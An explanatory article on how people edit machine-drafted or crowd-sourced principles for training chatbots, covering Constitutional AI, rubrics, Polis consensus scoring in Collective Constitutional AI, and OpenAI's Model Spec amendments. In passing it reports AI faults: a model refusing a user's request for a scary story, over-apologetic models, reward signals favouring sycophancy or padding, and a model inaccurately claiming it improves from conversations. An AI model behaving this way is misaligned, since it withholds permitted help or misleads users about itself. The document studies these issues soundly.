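# Human editing of machine-proposed principles for training AI systems

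## How written principles enter training, and where people edit them

Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text. Developers train these models to give some kinds of answer rather than others, and one way to do this is to use written principles. These are short instructions in ordinary language about which of two possible answers is better, or how the model should behave. The list or document that holds them is called a constitution. People wrote the early constitutions themselves. In some later projects, a language model drafts candidate principles, or an algorithm picks them from a larger pool, and people then edit the candidates before training begins, a step called curation.

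A candidate about length shows what the step involves. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, gave a language model pairs of answers together with people's choices between them, and asked it for rules that might explain the choices. One rule it produced was "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". They then tried the rule on 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. It applied to 97.1% of the pairs, and in 57.1% of those it picked the answer the visitor had picked. The lean towards length is slight, but it turns up almost everywhere. (The scornful wording may owe something to the request: one of the two prompts told the model that the aim was to find bad answers. "Prefer the longer, more detailed answer" would probably fit the same choices about as well, and would look harmless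 on a list.)

An editor who keeps this principle risks a model that pads its answers. Rewording it to "prefer the answer with as much detail as the question needs" helps only if whatever applies the principle can tell detail from padding. Deleting it is risky too, because people sometimes want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests of two techniques that remove the length signal from preference training. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. Those techniques change data and model architecture rather than a written list, so they are only a fairly close analogy for deleting a principle.

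### Preference pairs, reward models and judges

The raw material in that example is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Developers usually turn a large set of pairs into a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The standard recipe, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes, is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a person prefers the first is

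$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}},$$

so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels. In reinforcement learning the chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A preference label doesn't record why a person chose an answer. If people tended to pick answers that were longer, used bullet points, or agreed with them, the reward model can learn those habits too, even though they aren't written down anywhere.

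Written principles can enter training through an LLM judge, a language model that is given principles or criteria and chooses between answers or scores them. The judge can label pairs in place of people or supply the reward directly. Editing the text of a principle can therefore change the labels or rewards used in training.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made this practice well known with its Constitutional AI method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model to avoid harm without any human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles for revising answers and 16 for comparing them.

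1. Critique. A model that already follows instructions answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The researchers then append a critique request, which is the first half of a principle. One such request asks the model to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal.
2. Revision. The second half of the principle asks the model to rewrite the answer without that content. Each prompt goes through four rounds, with a principle drawn at random for each.
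3. Supervised training. The researchers train a fresh model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
4. AI-generated preference labels. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge sees the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the judge assigns to the two letters become the label.
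5. Reinforcement learning. The researchers train a preference model (another name for a reward model) on 182,831 of these labels together with 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, and train the chatbot against its scores.

The words of a principle therefore appear only in the critique request, the revision request and the judge's question. The examples in step 3 contain a prompt and a revised answer but no principle, and in step 5 the chatbot gets only a score, so an edit to a principle affects the finished model only through the critiques, revisions and labels it changes.

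Because principles are drawn at random, even a list that looks unranked weights each idea by how often it appears. With 16 principles, each one determines about 1/16 of the labels, or some 11,400 of the 182,831. An idea stated in two principles determines twice as many. An editor who adds a seventeenth principle slightly reduces the share of each of the others, and deleting one increases the share of the rest.

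The effect of written principles also depends on the model or rule that turns them into one decision. Bai and colleagues gave their judge one principle at a time, while Findeis and colleagues gave theirs the whole list at once, with an instruction to follow the rules where they apply and otherwise choose at random. How the judge's confidence is handled matters too. When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason step by step before answering, its probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1, and the trained model learned to give more extreme responses. They corrected this by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, without changing the principles.

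More recent training uses written principles at more stages. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that gives reasons and a general order of priority. Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations, model answers and rankings of possible answers, so the effect of one edited sentence is harder to trace than it was in 2022.

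### Rubrics

A constitution covers all prompts, or a large class of them. A rubric is a list of checkable criteria for answers to one task. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient when to seek emergency care. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "rubric" more broadly, for any structured set of explicit criteria.

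Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 such criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. A judge marks each criterion as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), each has a weight $w_j$, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

In the setup of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criteria can also have negative weights, and an answer earns credit for avoiding what they describe. Here, every criterion counts each time an answer is scored, and the weights are visible. But there can be too many rubrics for an editor to read them all. Gunjal and colleagues' medical set has about 20,000 prompts, each with its own rubric.

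### Who proposes and who curates

Candidate principles come from several sources. A model can derive them from preference data, as in Findeis and colleagues' work, or by summarising comments from the public. The public can also write the statements directly while an algorithm ranks them, as in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). A model can also break up an existing document. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric that grew to 329 items.

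The editors are often the researchers running the project, but they can also be company staff or experts in the field. Chen and colleagues describe one medical project in which a physician-led panel keeps refining yes-or-no criteria. Participants sometimes contribute too, usually by voting on candidate principles rather than rewording them. These groups have different knowledge and answer to different people, so saying only that a human edited the principles leaves out a lot.

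### Six editing operations

An editor can delete a principle such as "Select the response that includes redundant information", which Findeis and colleagues' method placed first in one of its constitutions. Deletion can stop a bias in the data from becoming an instruction, but it can also discard a real preference, such as one for longer responses. It may not remove the bias either, because the second principle in that constitution favoured detailed information and context, which often makes responses longer. Gaebler and colleagues warn that a rubric does not directly control behaviours it omits, and that training pressure may shift onto them.

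Editors sometimes merge similar principles. Huang and colleagues combined a public statement asking for thoughtful and truthful answers with another asking for honest information, so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several people had submitted it (the random-drawing problem above). But repetition may reflect how much people care about an idea, and a merged principle can combine qualities that conflict. Gaebler and colleagues instead split one item on political balance into two, which score left-leaning and right-leaning arguments separately. The effect of removing duplicates is unclear. Findeis and colleagues flipped the labels in one dataset so that they ran against the model's own inclinations. On that dataset, agreement with the labels was 66.4% with duplicates removed and 70.0% with them left in, a gap smaller than the spread between runs.

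Some edits reword a principle. In Huang and colleagues' list, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The change turns a general wish into an instruction that a judge can use to compare two answers. It also replaces a standard that an answer can meet with a comparison that has no upper limit, since one of the two answers is always more respectful. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from over-reactive or accusatory answers, and thought that behaviour improved, though they gave no measurement. *Claude's Constitution*, a 2023 Anthropic post about the list that the company then used, reports that much longer and more specific principles tended to generalise worse. This report is also based on experience and includes no figures.

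Anthropic added principles against answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious or overly-reactive" after models trained this way became judgmental or annoying. An added principle can address a fault that no candidate principle covers, perhaps because the fault appears only after training. But adding principles lets editors introduce more of their own opinions than any other kind of edit does, and a new principle may conflict with the old ones.

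*Rank or weight.* An editor can change which answer scores higher by changing the weights in a rubric, without changing its wording. Suppose three criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and an answer's score is the share of the total weight it meets. An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 0.65, and one that meets the first and second scores 0.85. If the editor raises the third weight to 1.0, the scores become 0.74 and 0.63, and the order flips. Gaebler and colleagues fitted initial weights to rankings of answers that models had made using Anthropic's constitution. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight rewarded sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), although the constitution discourages it. After the researchers set a penalty by hand, the trained model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it. But when they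 raised the weight on helpfulness, answers became more harmful as well as more helpful.

A reviewer may approve a principle such as "Choose the response that is most friendly" without changing it. This step can catch an unacceptable candidate before training and make somebody answerable for the list. But a reviewer who reads only the wording could easily approve a principle that sounds sensible and works badly. For example, the first machine-written sycophancy item in Gaebler and colleagues' rubric scored features such as praise, which can be deserved. The researchers replaced it with a check on whether the model's judgment changes once the user's opinion is removed from the prompt.

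### Curated, automatically refined and human-written principles

Software can do most of these operations without human involvement, which is called automatic refinement. Findeis and colleagues' program groups similar candidates, keeps one at random from each group, and drops those that don't help recover the original labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models propose criteria and another module merges them. Gaebler and colleagues used "editor agents", models that reworded items when a judge scored the same answers inconsistently.

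Automatic refinement can produce results that look just like a human edit, but the reasons for the changes differ. A program that filters principles by agreement with the labels will keep the redundancy principle because it helps predict what people chose, whereas a person can remove it for a reason that isn't in the data. The success of automatic refinement is therefore evidence that cleaning up a list is useful, but little evidence of what human judgment adds.

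Writing principles unaided differs from editing a machine's draft. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in an ad hoc way for research. For HealthBench, a medical test set, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Work like this shows what people ask for when they start without a draft. Someone who starts from a machine's draft may accept wording they would never have written, or notice an omission because the rest is already there.

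Published labels do not always distinguish these cases. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics into expert-written, automated and human-in-the-loop. The last group includes projects in which experts refine a model's draft, but also one in which clinicians write the rubric and models check it. Many projects mix these approaches. In Gunjal and colleagues' runs with explicit weights, models wrote every criterion and tagged it as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The only human editing was the researchers' choice of a number for each of the four tags.

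## A documented public project: Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about a thousand Americans for rules that a chatbot should follow. They turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it. Huang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, published the statements, the votes, the final principles and many of the editing decisions. For some principles, a reader can trace a participant's statement to the instruction used in training.

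People wrote every statement in this project, and no language model reworded them. An algorithm grouped the voters and computed the scores that the researchers used to choose statements. So the experiment shows people editing an algorithm's selection, but it provides little evidence about how people treat model-written text.

### What participants wrote and what the moderators removed

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Everyone in the sample had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. The researchers added this filter because unfiltered pilots had produced confused and off-topic statements. As a result, the "public" in this project included only people who were already following the subject.

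Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions. Polis shows short statements, and people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on each. After 30 votes, participants could add a statement of their own for others to vote on. In total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 votes each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that looks like the number of votes per statement.)

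The researchers started the discussion with 21 seed statements to show what a usable statement looks like. Seven drew on the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude, which Huang and colleagues call the Standard constitution. Some of the others were deliberately contentious, such as "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities".

CIP moderated the submissions alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or badly phrased, along with requests for things that a constitution can't achieve. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of reporting anything. That judgment depends on what chatbots could do in 2023. CIP also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Where it could, it reworded statements instead of deleting them. For example,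 it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of those submitted. Huang and colleagues publish examples of the statements CIP removed but don't count them by reason, so it's unclear how many were spam and how many were removed over disagreement about what belongs in a constitution.

### Group-aware consensus

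Polis treats the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It fills the gaps with each statement's average vote, places people on a plane so that those who voted alike lie close together, and divides them into clusters. In 2023 this produced two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. (The total exceeds 1,002 because the researchers later removed invalid participants.)

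Each statement $s$ then gets a score called group-aware consensus, which is the product, over the set of groups $G$, of the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If no one in one group agrees, the score is 0, no matter how many people in the other group do. A "pass" vote lowers the score as much as a "disagree" vote, since only agreement counts.

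*Group Informed Consensus*, a short explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, estimates each chance by adding 1 to the number of agreeing votes and dividing by the total number of votes plus 2. A statement nobody has voted on therefore starts at one half in each group. Multiplying the chances is meant to prevent "tyranny of the majority", because even a small group can greatly lower the product by opposing a statement together.

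According to the same explanation, the score can change a lot with the choice of groups. The score also depends on the number of groups. Agreement of 85% in each of two groups gives 0.72, while 85% in each of three gives 0.61, so a fixed cutoff becomes much stricter if the clustering produces one more group.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Structure of Bridging*, which studies scores meant to find statements that people with opposing views both accept. They criticise Polis for relying on a single division of the participants, which may miss other important divisions. Suppose people with disabilities make up 10% of each group and all reject a statement that everybody else accepts. Agreement is then 90% in both groups, and the statement still gets a high score of 0.81. Their alternative takes every other statement in turn, splits people into those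 who approve and those who disapprove of it, scores the original statement on that split, and averages the results. The average would reflect the split between people with and without disabilities if another statement had divided them that way, though only as one split among many.

Blair and colleagues also found that missing votes affected their scores considerably less than Polis's. Their main tests used French presidential elections and a Polis discussion of Seattle's minimum wage, so they don't show how the 2023 list would have changed. But missing votes were common in 2023, when people voted on about 14% of the 275 statements on average (38 each).

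The scores are therefore less precise than three decimal places suggest. If all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139, with roughly 49 from the smaller group. At 49 votes and a true agreement rate of 85%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The cutoff fell between 0.70 and 0.74, and two statements with those scores could easily swap places if the researchers asked another thousand people.

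### Splitting, merging and rewriting

Scores across the 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The scores ranked the statements but had no natural cutoff. The researchers based the cutoff on Anthropic's own constitution, which by their count contained 95 distinct ideas in 58 principles, because they hadn't changed the training method and thought it was more likely to work on a list of similar length and density.

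Two people independently split the public statements into ideas and settled their differences by consensus. The team then took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 ideas, which put the effective threshold at 0.723. The way the two people counted ideas therefore helped to set the threshold. For example, counting "thoughtful and truthful answers" as two ideas instead of one would use up an extra place among the 95 and could keep out a lower-scoring statement.

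Next, three people independently merged similar statements, again settling differences by consensus. They reduced ten statements about objectivity to four. One participant had written that the AI should show concern for all, keep its opinions to itself and stick with facts. The editors merged this with a statement about being unbiased and stating only proven facts into "The AI should stick with facts over opinion", which left out concern for all. In another case, they merged a participant's "AI should help the human as much as they possibly can" with the researchers' own seed statement about being "as helpful to the user as possible", and kept the seed's wording.

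The editors also left some similar principles unmerged. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the final 75 principles, at least four of which call in similar terms for truthful or accurate answers. Because training draws principles at random, the chance of drawing one about truthfulness is at least four in 75, compared with one in 75 for accessibility for people with disabilities, a principle the editors had merged from three statements. In the published table of merges, the principle on accepting different kinds of people has two statements about asking for clarification listed as its sources, evidently a copying error, and its real sources are missing.

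The last edit turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two answers, usually beginning "Choose the response that...". The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but the new format still changed meanings. The harassment statement, for example, went from a rule about what the AI does to a rule about how users see it, with a preference for the answer "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users".

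Two of the researchers' sample conversations suggest that such changes can matter. One principle read "Choose the response that is least scary." When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's wrote one. A person can easily want an AI that isn't frightening and still enjoy a ghost story. Another principle favoured answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as getting smarter with more data. The other model answered, more accurately, that conversations don't change what it knows. A wish about how the system should develop had become a reward for answers that claim development. (The researchers chose prompts likely to bring out differences, so these are illustrations and not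 rates.)

In their October 2023 post about the project, Huang and colleagues describe an alternative template that asks for the response "most consistent with statement X", where X is the public's unedited wording. They rejected it because it departed from the style of the constitution that they knew worked.

### Why votes do not carry over to merged text

Each score belongs to the exact sentence on which people voted. Suppose that statement A has 95% agreement in both groups, and statement B has 90% in one group and 82% in the other. Their scores are

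$$0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.90 \times 0.82 = 0.74,$$

so both pass the threshold of 0.723. Now an editor joins them into one sentence, and a voter agrees with it only if they agree with both parts. If a share $a$ of a group agrees with A and a share $b$ agrees with B, the share that agrees with both lies between

$$a + b - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min(a, b).$$

The lower figure applies when nobody withholds agreement from both statements, and the upper one when the two sets of objectors overlap as far as possible. For the first group this gives between 85% and 90%, and for the second between 77% and 82%. The merged statement's score can therefore lie anywhere from

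$$0.85 \times 0.77 = 0.65 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.90 \times 0.82 = 0.74.$$

Most of that range is below the threshold. If opinions on A and B are independent, the score is 0.67. Even if four-fifths of A's objectors in each group also object to B, the score is 0.89 × 0.81 = 0.721, just below the threshold. Adding a third statement makes the problem worse. Three statements with 95% agreement in both groups each score 0.90, but their combination could score as little as 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225.

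Real voters may be less strict than this. Some might agree with a merged sentence because they like its general idea, so it could score higher than B did alone. The effect of merging also depends on which statements the editors merge. The same people probably agree that an AI should not say racist things and that it should not encourage racism, so joining those statements is fairly safe. Another principle joins the common good, robust peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities, and a person could reasonably want a chatbot to promote one of these without the others.

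In either case, and also when a statement was reworded, the old votes can't settle the matter because nobody voted on the new text. The published process ends with the researchers' edits and has no second vote, so although the public agreed to many of the statements used to write the 75 principles, its agreement to the principles themselves is unproven.

### Control of the candidate list

Voters can choose only among the statements they are shown, so whoever controls the list has power over the result even if votes are free and counted correctly. Political scientists call this agenda control. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, examines how the platform's developer, the convener and the participants each shape a conversation, and treats the changing set of statements as an essential part of the design. In the 2023 experiment, the conveners chose the platform,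 screened the participants, wrote the seed statements, moderated the submissions and set the length of the final list.

Huang and colleagues considered the seed statements unlikely to have made a material difference. With 275 statements to vote on, only the first few voters were more likely to see seeds than other people's contributions. However, the wording of nine of the 21 seeds survives in the final 75 principles, including five of the seven that drew on Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic gives two examples of public principles that resemble its own. One, about "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", is a seed statement that the researchers had based on Anthropic's constitution.

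Participants did vote for these seeds, and they could have rejected them, as they rejected many others. None of the eight seeds that the researchers had tagged as potentially controversial made it into the list in recognisable wording. Five principles also can't explain why about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlap. But approving a sentence that somebody else wrote is weaker evidence of what people want than writing the same sentence unprompted, and comparing the two constitutions mixes these kinds of evidence.

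Moderation also gave the conveners indirect power over the statements they kept. Polis forms its opinion groups from votes, so deleting a contentious statement can change who belongs to which group, and therefore how the remaining statements score. This is true even if the deleted statement had no chance of reaching the constitution.

The researchers were open about most of this. They had two or three people work independently on splitting and merging, and they published their data so that others could make different choices. Independent work guards against one person's mistakes and quirks but is less effective against assumptions the whole team shares. The paper doesn't report how often the editors disagreed before they talked. In their post, the researchers say they are unsure whether removing duplicates was the right trade-off, since keeping them might have reflected majority opinion better.

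### The training comparison

The researchers then trained two models the same size as Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model of the time, one using the 75 public principles and the other using Anthropic's 58. Both used the same pre-training data, human feedback on helpfulness, prompts, settings, number of training steps and random seeds, so the constitution was the only deliberate difference.

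| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, language understanding (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness" in the table, "harmlessness" in the text (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Ability was practically unchanged. Human raters talked with two models at once and picked the better response at each turn, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo scores turn these comparisons into ratings, with the released Claude Instant 1.2 fixed at zero. The gap in helpfulness is well within the error.

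The other rater score is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues label it "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text. Raters slightly favoured the Standard model if a higher number means more harmless, and the public model if it means more harmful. A win rate would naturally be higher for better behaviour, so the Standard model was probably a little ahead. Huang and colleagues describe the gap as only just statistically significant and interpret it as the Standard model being "slightly more helpful", which fits neither label. The earlier post reports no significant difference. The gap is small under either reading, since 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

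The clearest difference was in social bias, measured with BBQ, a test that asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public model scored as less biased in all nine dimensions tested, with the largest reductions for disability status and physical appearance. The researchers suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the result for physical appearance, which none of the 75 principles mentions.

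Another possible explanation is that the public model more often declines to take sides. This would help on BBQ, where the unbiased response is often to say that the question doesn't contain the answer. The evidence comes from OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans of different political leanings. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives, but the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of its principles about impartiality. The nine bias results also all come from one pair of models, so they are not nine independent confirmations.

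None of these results isolates the effect of editing. The public and Standard constitutions differ in who wrote the original ideas, which subjects they cover, how many principles they have, and whether they mostly encourage good behaviour or discourage bad. The researchers also merged and reworded the public's statements. They trained no model on the unedited statements, so the lower bias could be due to what participants wrote, the editing, or both. Editing could even have weakened a larger effect. Training another model with the template that left the public's wording alone would have provided the missing comparison.

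The training prompts also limited how much any edit could visibly affect the models. The researchers trained both models on the same prompts, which were designed to provoke harmful answers, and later called this "likely a mistake". A principle about accommodating people with disabilities has little effect if few prompts raise the subject. Choices outside the constitution also mattered a lot. Early versions of both models were so apologetic that they answered "hey" by saying sorry for previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data, without changing either constitution.

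### Majority rule and legitimacy

CIP called the experiment a success and was more excited about the process than about the resulting model. A December 2023 policy memo on the work of Huang and colleagues describes the method as one that "incorporates public input directly into AI models". "Directly" is too strong, given how many hands the statements passed through. But critics have mostly focused on the larger question of whether a process like this can give a constitution any democratic authority.

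Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, sees promise in the experiment but describes it as a kind of majority rule. Principles that most participants chose would govern the model in every conversation, even with people who reject them. He points to statements that sharply divided the two opinion groups, such as those about marginalised communities and about putting the common good before individual rights.

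This description of the scoring is a bit unfair. Suppose a statement has 85% agreement overall and the two groups are in the proportions of the raw data. If everyone in the larger group agrees, only about 57% of the smaller group does, and the score, which is the product of the two groups' agreement rates, is 0.57, a clear fail. If everyone in the smaller group agrees along with 77% of the larger, the score is 0.77 and the statement passes. Multiplying the rates therefore gives the smaller group more protection than its size alone would. Neither of Caputo's two examples was included in the constitution.

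But his wider point still holds. A statement could pass even if 14% of each group did not agree with it, and the principle would still apply to them. Leaving out divisive subjects isn't neutral either, because when a user raises one, the model's response depends on the remaining principles and the rest of its training. Caputo raises the possibility of letting people set the values of the AI they use privately. That would work for tone or religious advice, but less well for principles that protect people other than the user, such as the public constitution's rule against responses that could be used for scams.

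Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that the seriousness of the imposition depends partly on whether people have alternatives. In their example, an assistant refuses to buy meat. The refusal coerces nobody if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, but it might if that assistant has become the standard way to shop. On this view, a market with several differently trained models would partly achieve what critics want from democratic procedure, whoever wrote the constitutions.

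They also raise two difficulties for public constitutions. First, what everybody can accept may be only the "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to guide a model. For example, no one would object to "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", one of the 75 principles, but it gives a judge almost no guidance. Consensus scoring probably favours such sentences, since a vague statement gives people less to object to. Second, a democratic procedure needs rules, and somebody has to justify those rules before the procedure can justify anything else. In 2023, the number of ideas on the list came from Anthropic's own constitution, not from a vote by participants.

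In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) objects that company constitutions don't come from a political community that governs itself. He proposes a process shaped like an hourglass. The public first learns about the subject and contributes ideas, a small group of experts and representatives then drafts the text out of public view, and finally the public debates and ratifies the draft. The resulting constitution would bind every advanced model used in the country. In this scheme, the final ratification makes editing by a few people acceptable.

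The 2023 experiment gathered statements from many people, and a small group condensed them into principles, but the public did not then review the result. The result was also not binding. The instructions told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but Caputo notes, citing a newspaper report from the time of the announcement, that Claude kept its company-written constitution. However, the researchers presented the work as preliminary and disclaimed any mandate from the American public.

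A vote on the finished text would have answered part of Abiri's objection and shown whether the merged and reworded principles still had as much support as the statements they came from. This vote could have been smaller than the first, since the same 38,252 votes spread over 75 principles instead of 275 statements would have given each principle about 510.

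## Company case reports: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

In August 2025 OpenAI reported an exercise in which a model drafted some of the proposed changes to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. In Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, no language model drafted any of the principles. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is written mainly for human readers, though OpenAI also trains its models towards it and tests them against it. Because the proposals were amendments to an existing public document, outsiders can check later versions to see which ones OpenAI adopted.

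Each rule in the Spec has an authority level. Users and developers can't override the highest-level rules, such as those against helping to make a bomb. Lower-level rules are defaults, so a user who asks for a roast will normally get one despite the rule against abuse. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change higher-level rules.

### What the participants did

According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, but wasn't asked to read the Spec. Three of the answers were meant to represent different realistic opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. Participants also scored criteria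 that OpenAI had prepared, and could add their own.

OpenAI also chose the prompts, which were synthetic and covered parts of the Spec that the researchers thought people might reasonably dispute, including fairness, erotica and political persuasion. In one, a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In another, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. As with the seed statements and moderation in the 2023 project, this gave the organisers some control over the result, because participants could reveal disagreement only on subjects OpenAI had chosen.

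### The Model Spec Ranker

To compare people's preferences with the Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers) and had it rank the same four answers. OpenAI calls this model the Model Spec Ranker. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, a typical participant agreed with the ranker on nearly five of the six possible pairs.

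Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. GPT-5 Thinking also matched conversations to the relevant sections of the Spec, so this breakdown depends on its judgment at two steps.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI points out that the ranker's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The ranker might therefore agree with people nearly as often without the Spec, but OpenAI reports no run that tests this. The problem is worst where the Spec is vague. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could support several rankings of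 the same answers.

### Two ways to draft an amendment

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. One was an automated loop in which a reasoning model reviewed the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, read the participants' explanations, and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again under the changed text, and the loop kept the proposals that raised agreement with participants. The researchers ran one version that read large batches of conversations to find broad patterns and another that read one conversation at a time to find subtle problems, but the two versions' proposals overlapped substantially.

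In the other loop, which OpenAI calls "human-first", a researcher read the preferences as a whole and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted, or didn't address the intent behind each change.

The two loops tested different things. Suppose participants keep preferring the more balanced of two answers to a political question, and the balanced answer is usually longer. An amendment to make political answers longer could pass the automated test, because it helps the ranker reproduce the rankings. It would probably fail the other test, because participants would mention balance, not length, in their explanations.

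The human-first test has the opposite weakness, because it examines only intent. A researcher might propose that the model should respond to signs of distress, and the explanations might support this, but the test wouldn't reveal whether the ranker applied the new sentence to every user who mentions a bad day. Running the researchers' amendments through the ranker as well would have addressed both weaknesses, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

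OpenAI gives one example of something that only the human-first loop caught, in which the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent in a conversation. The automated loop may have missed this because rankings record only which answer people preferred, and participants who thought the danger was obvious might not have mentioned it in their explanations. Still, this is a single case that the researchers selected themselves. OpenAI doesn't say how many proposals each loop produced, how many survived, or whether the automated loop caught anything that the researcher missed. The main drawback OpenAI gives for the human-first loop is that it doesn't scale to many more participants.

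OpenAI acknowledges that the automated loop also depends on the choice of ranker. If the ranker misreads a rule that is clear to people, the loop may change a sentence that had nothing wrong with it. If the ranker prefers what people prefer even where the Spec says otherwise, no disagreement shows up and the faulty sentence stays.

### Internal review

Proposals from this process then went through OpenAI's internal review, during which the researchers revised them by hand, including those a model had drafted. But OpenAI doesn't say which loop produced the adopted amendments, so it's unclear whether reviewers treated a model's drafts differently from a colleague's.

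The reviewers considered participants' preferences together with safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the data couldn't reveal. They asked, for example, whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, and whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended. Participants had judged one conversation at a time, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI says people who judged erotica, for instance, weren't asked to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the model.

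The researchers distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where participants wanted something that the Spec's principles already supported but its wording left open. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, lists one proposal that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever its subject | Adopted | Clarifies an existing permission |
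| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work on safeguards |

The adopted amendment was small. According to OwnYourAI, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" under the same condition, whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign. This gives the model less reason to refuse a speech merely because it supports a named candidate. On political content, OpenAI reworded the Spec only where it already agreed with participants, so those who wanted tailored content got nothing from the change.

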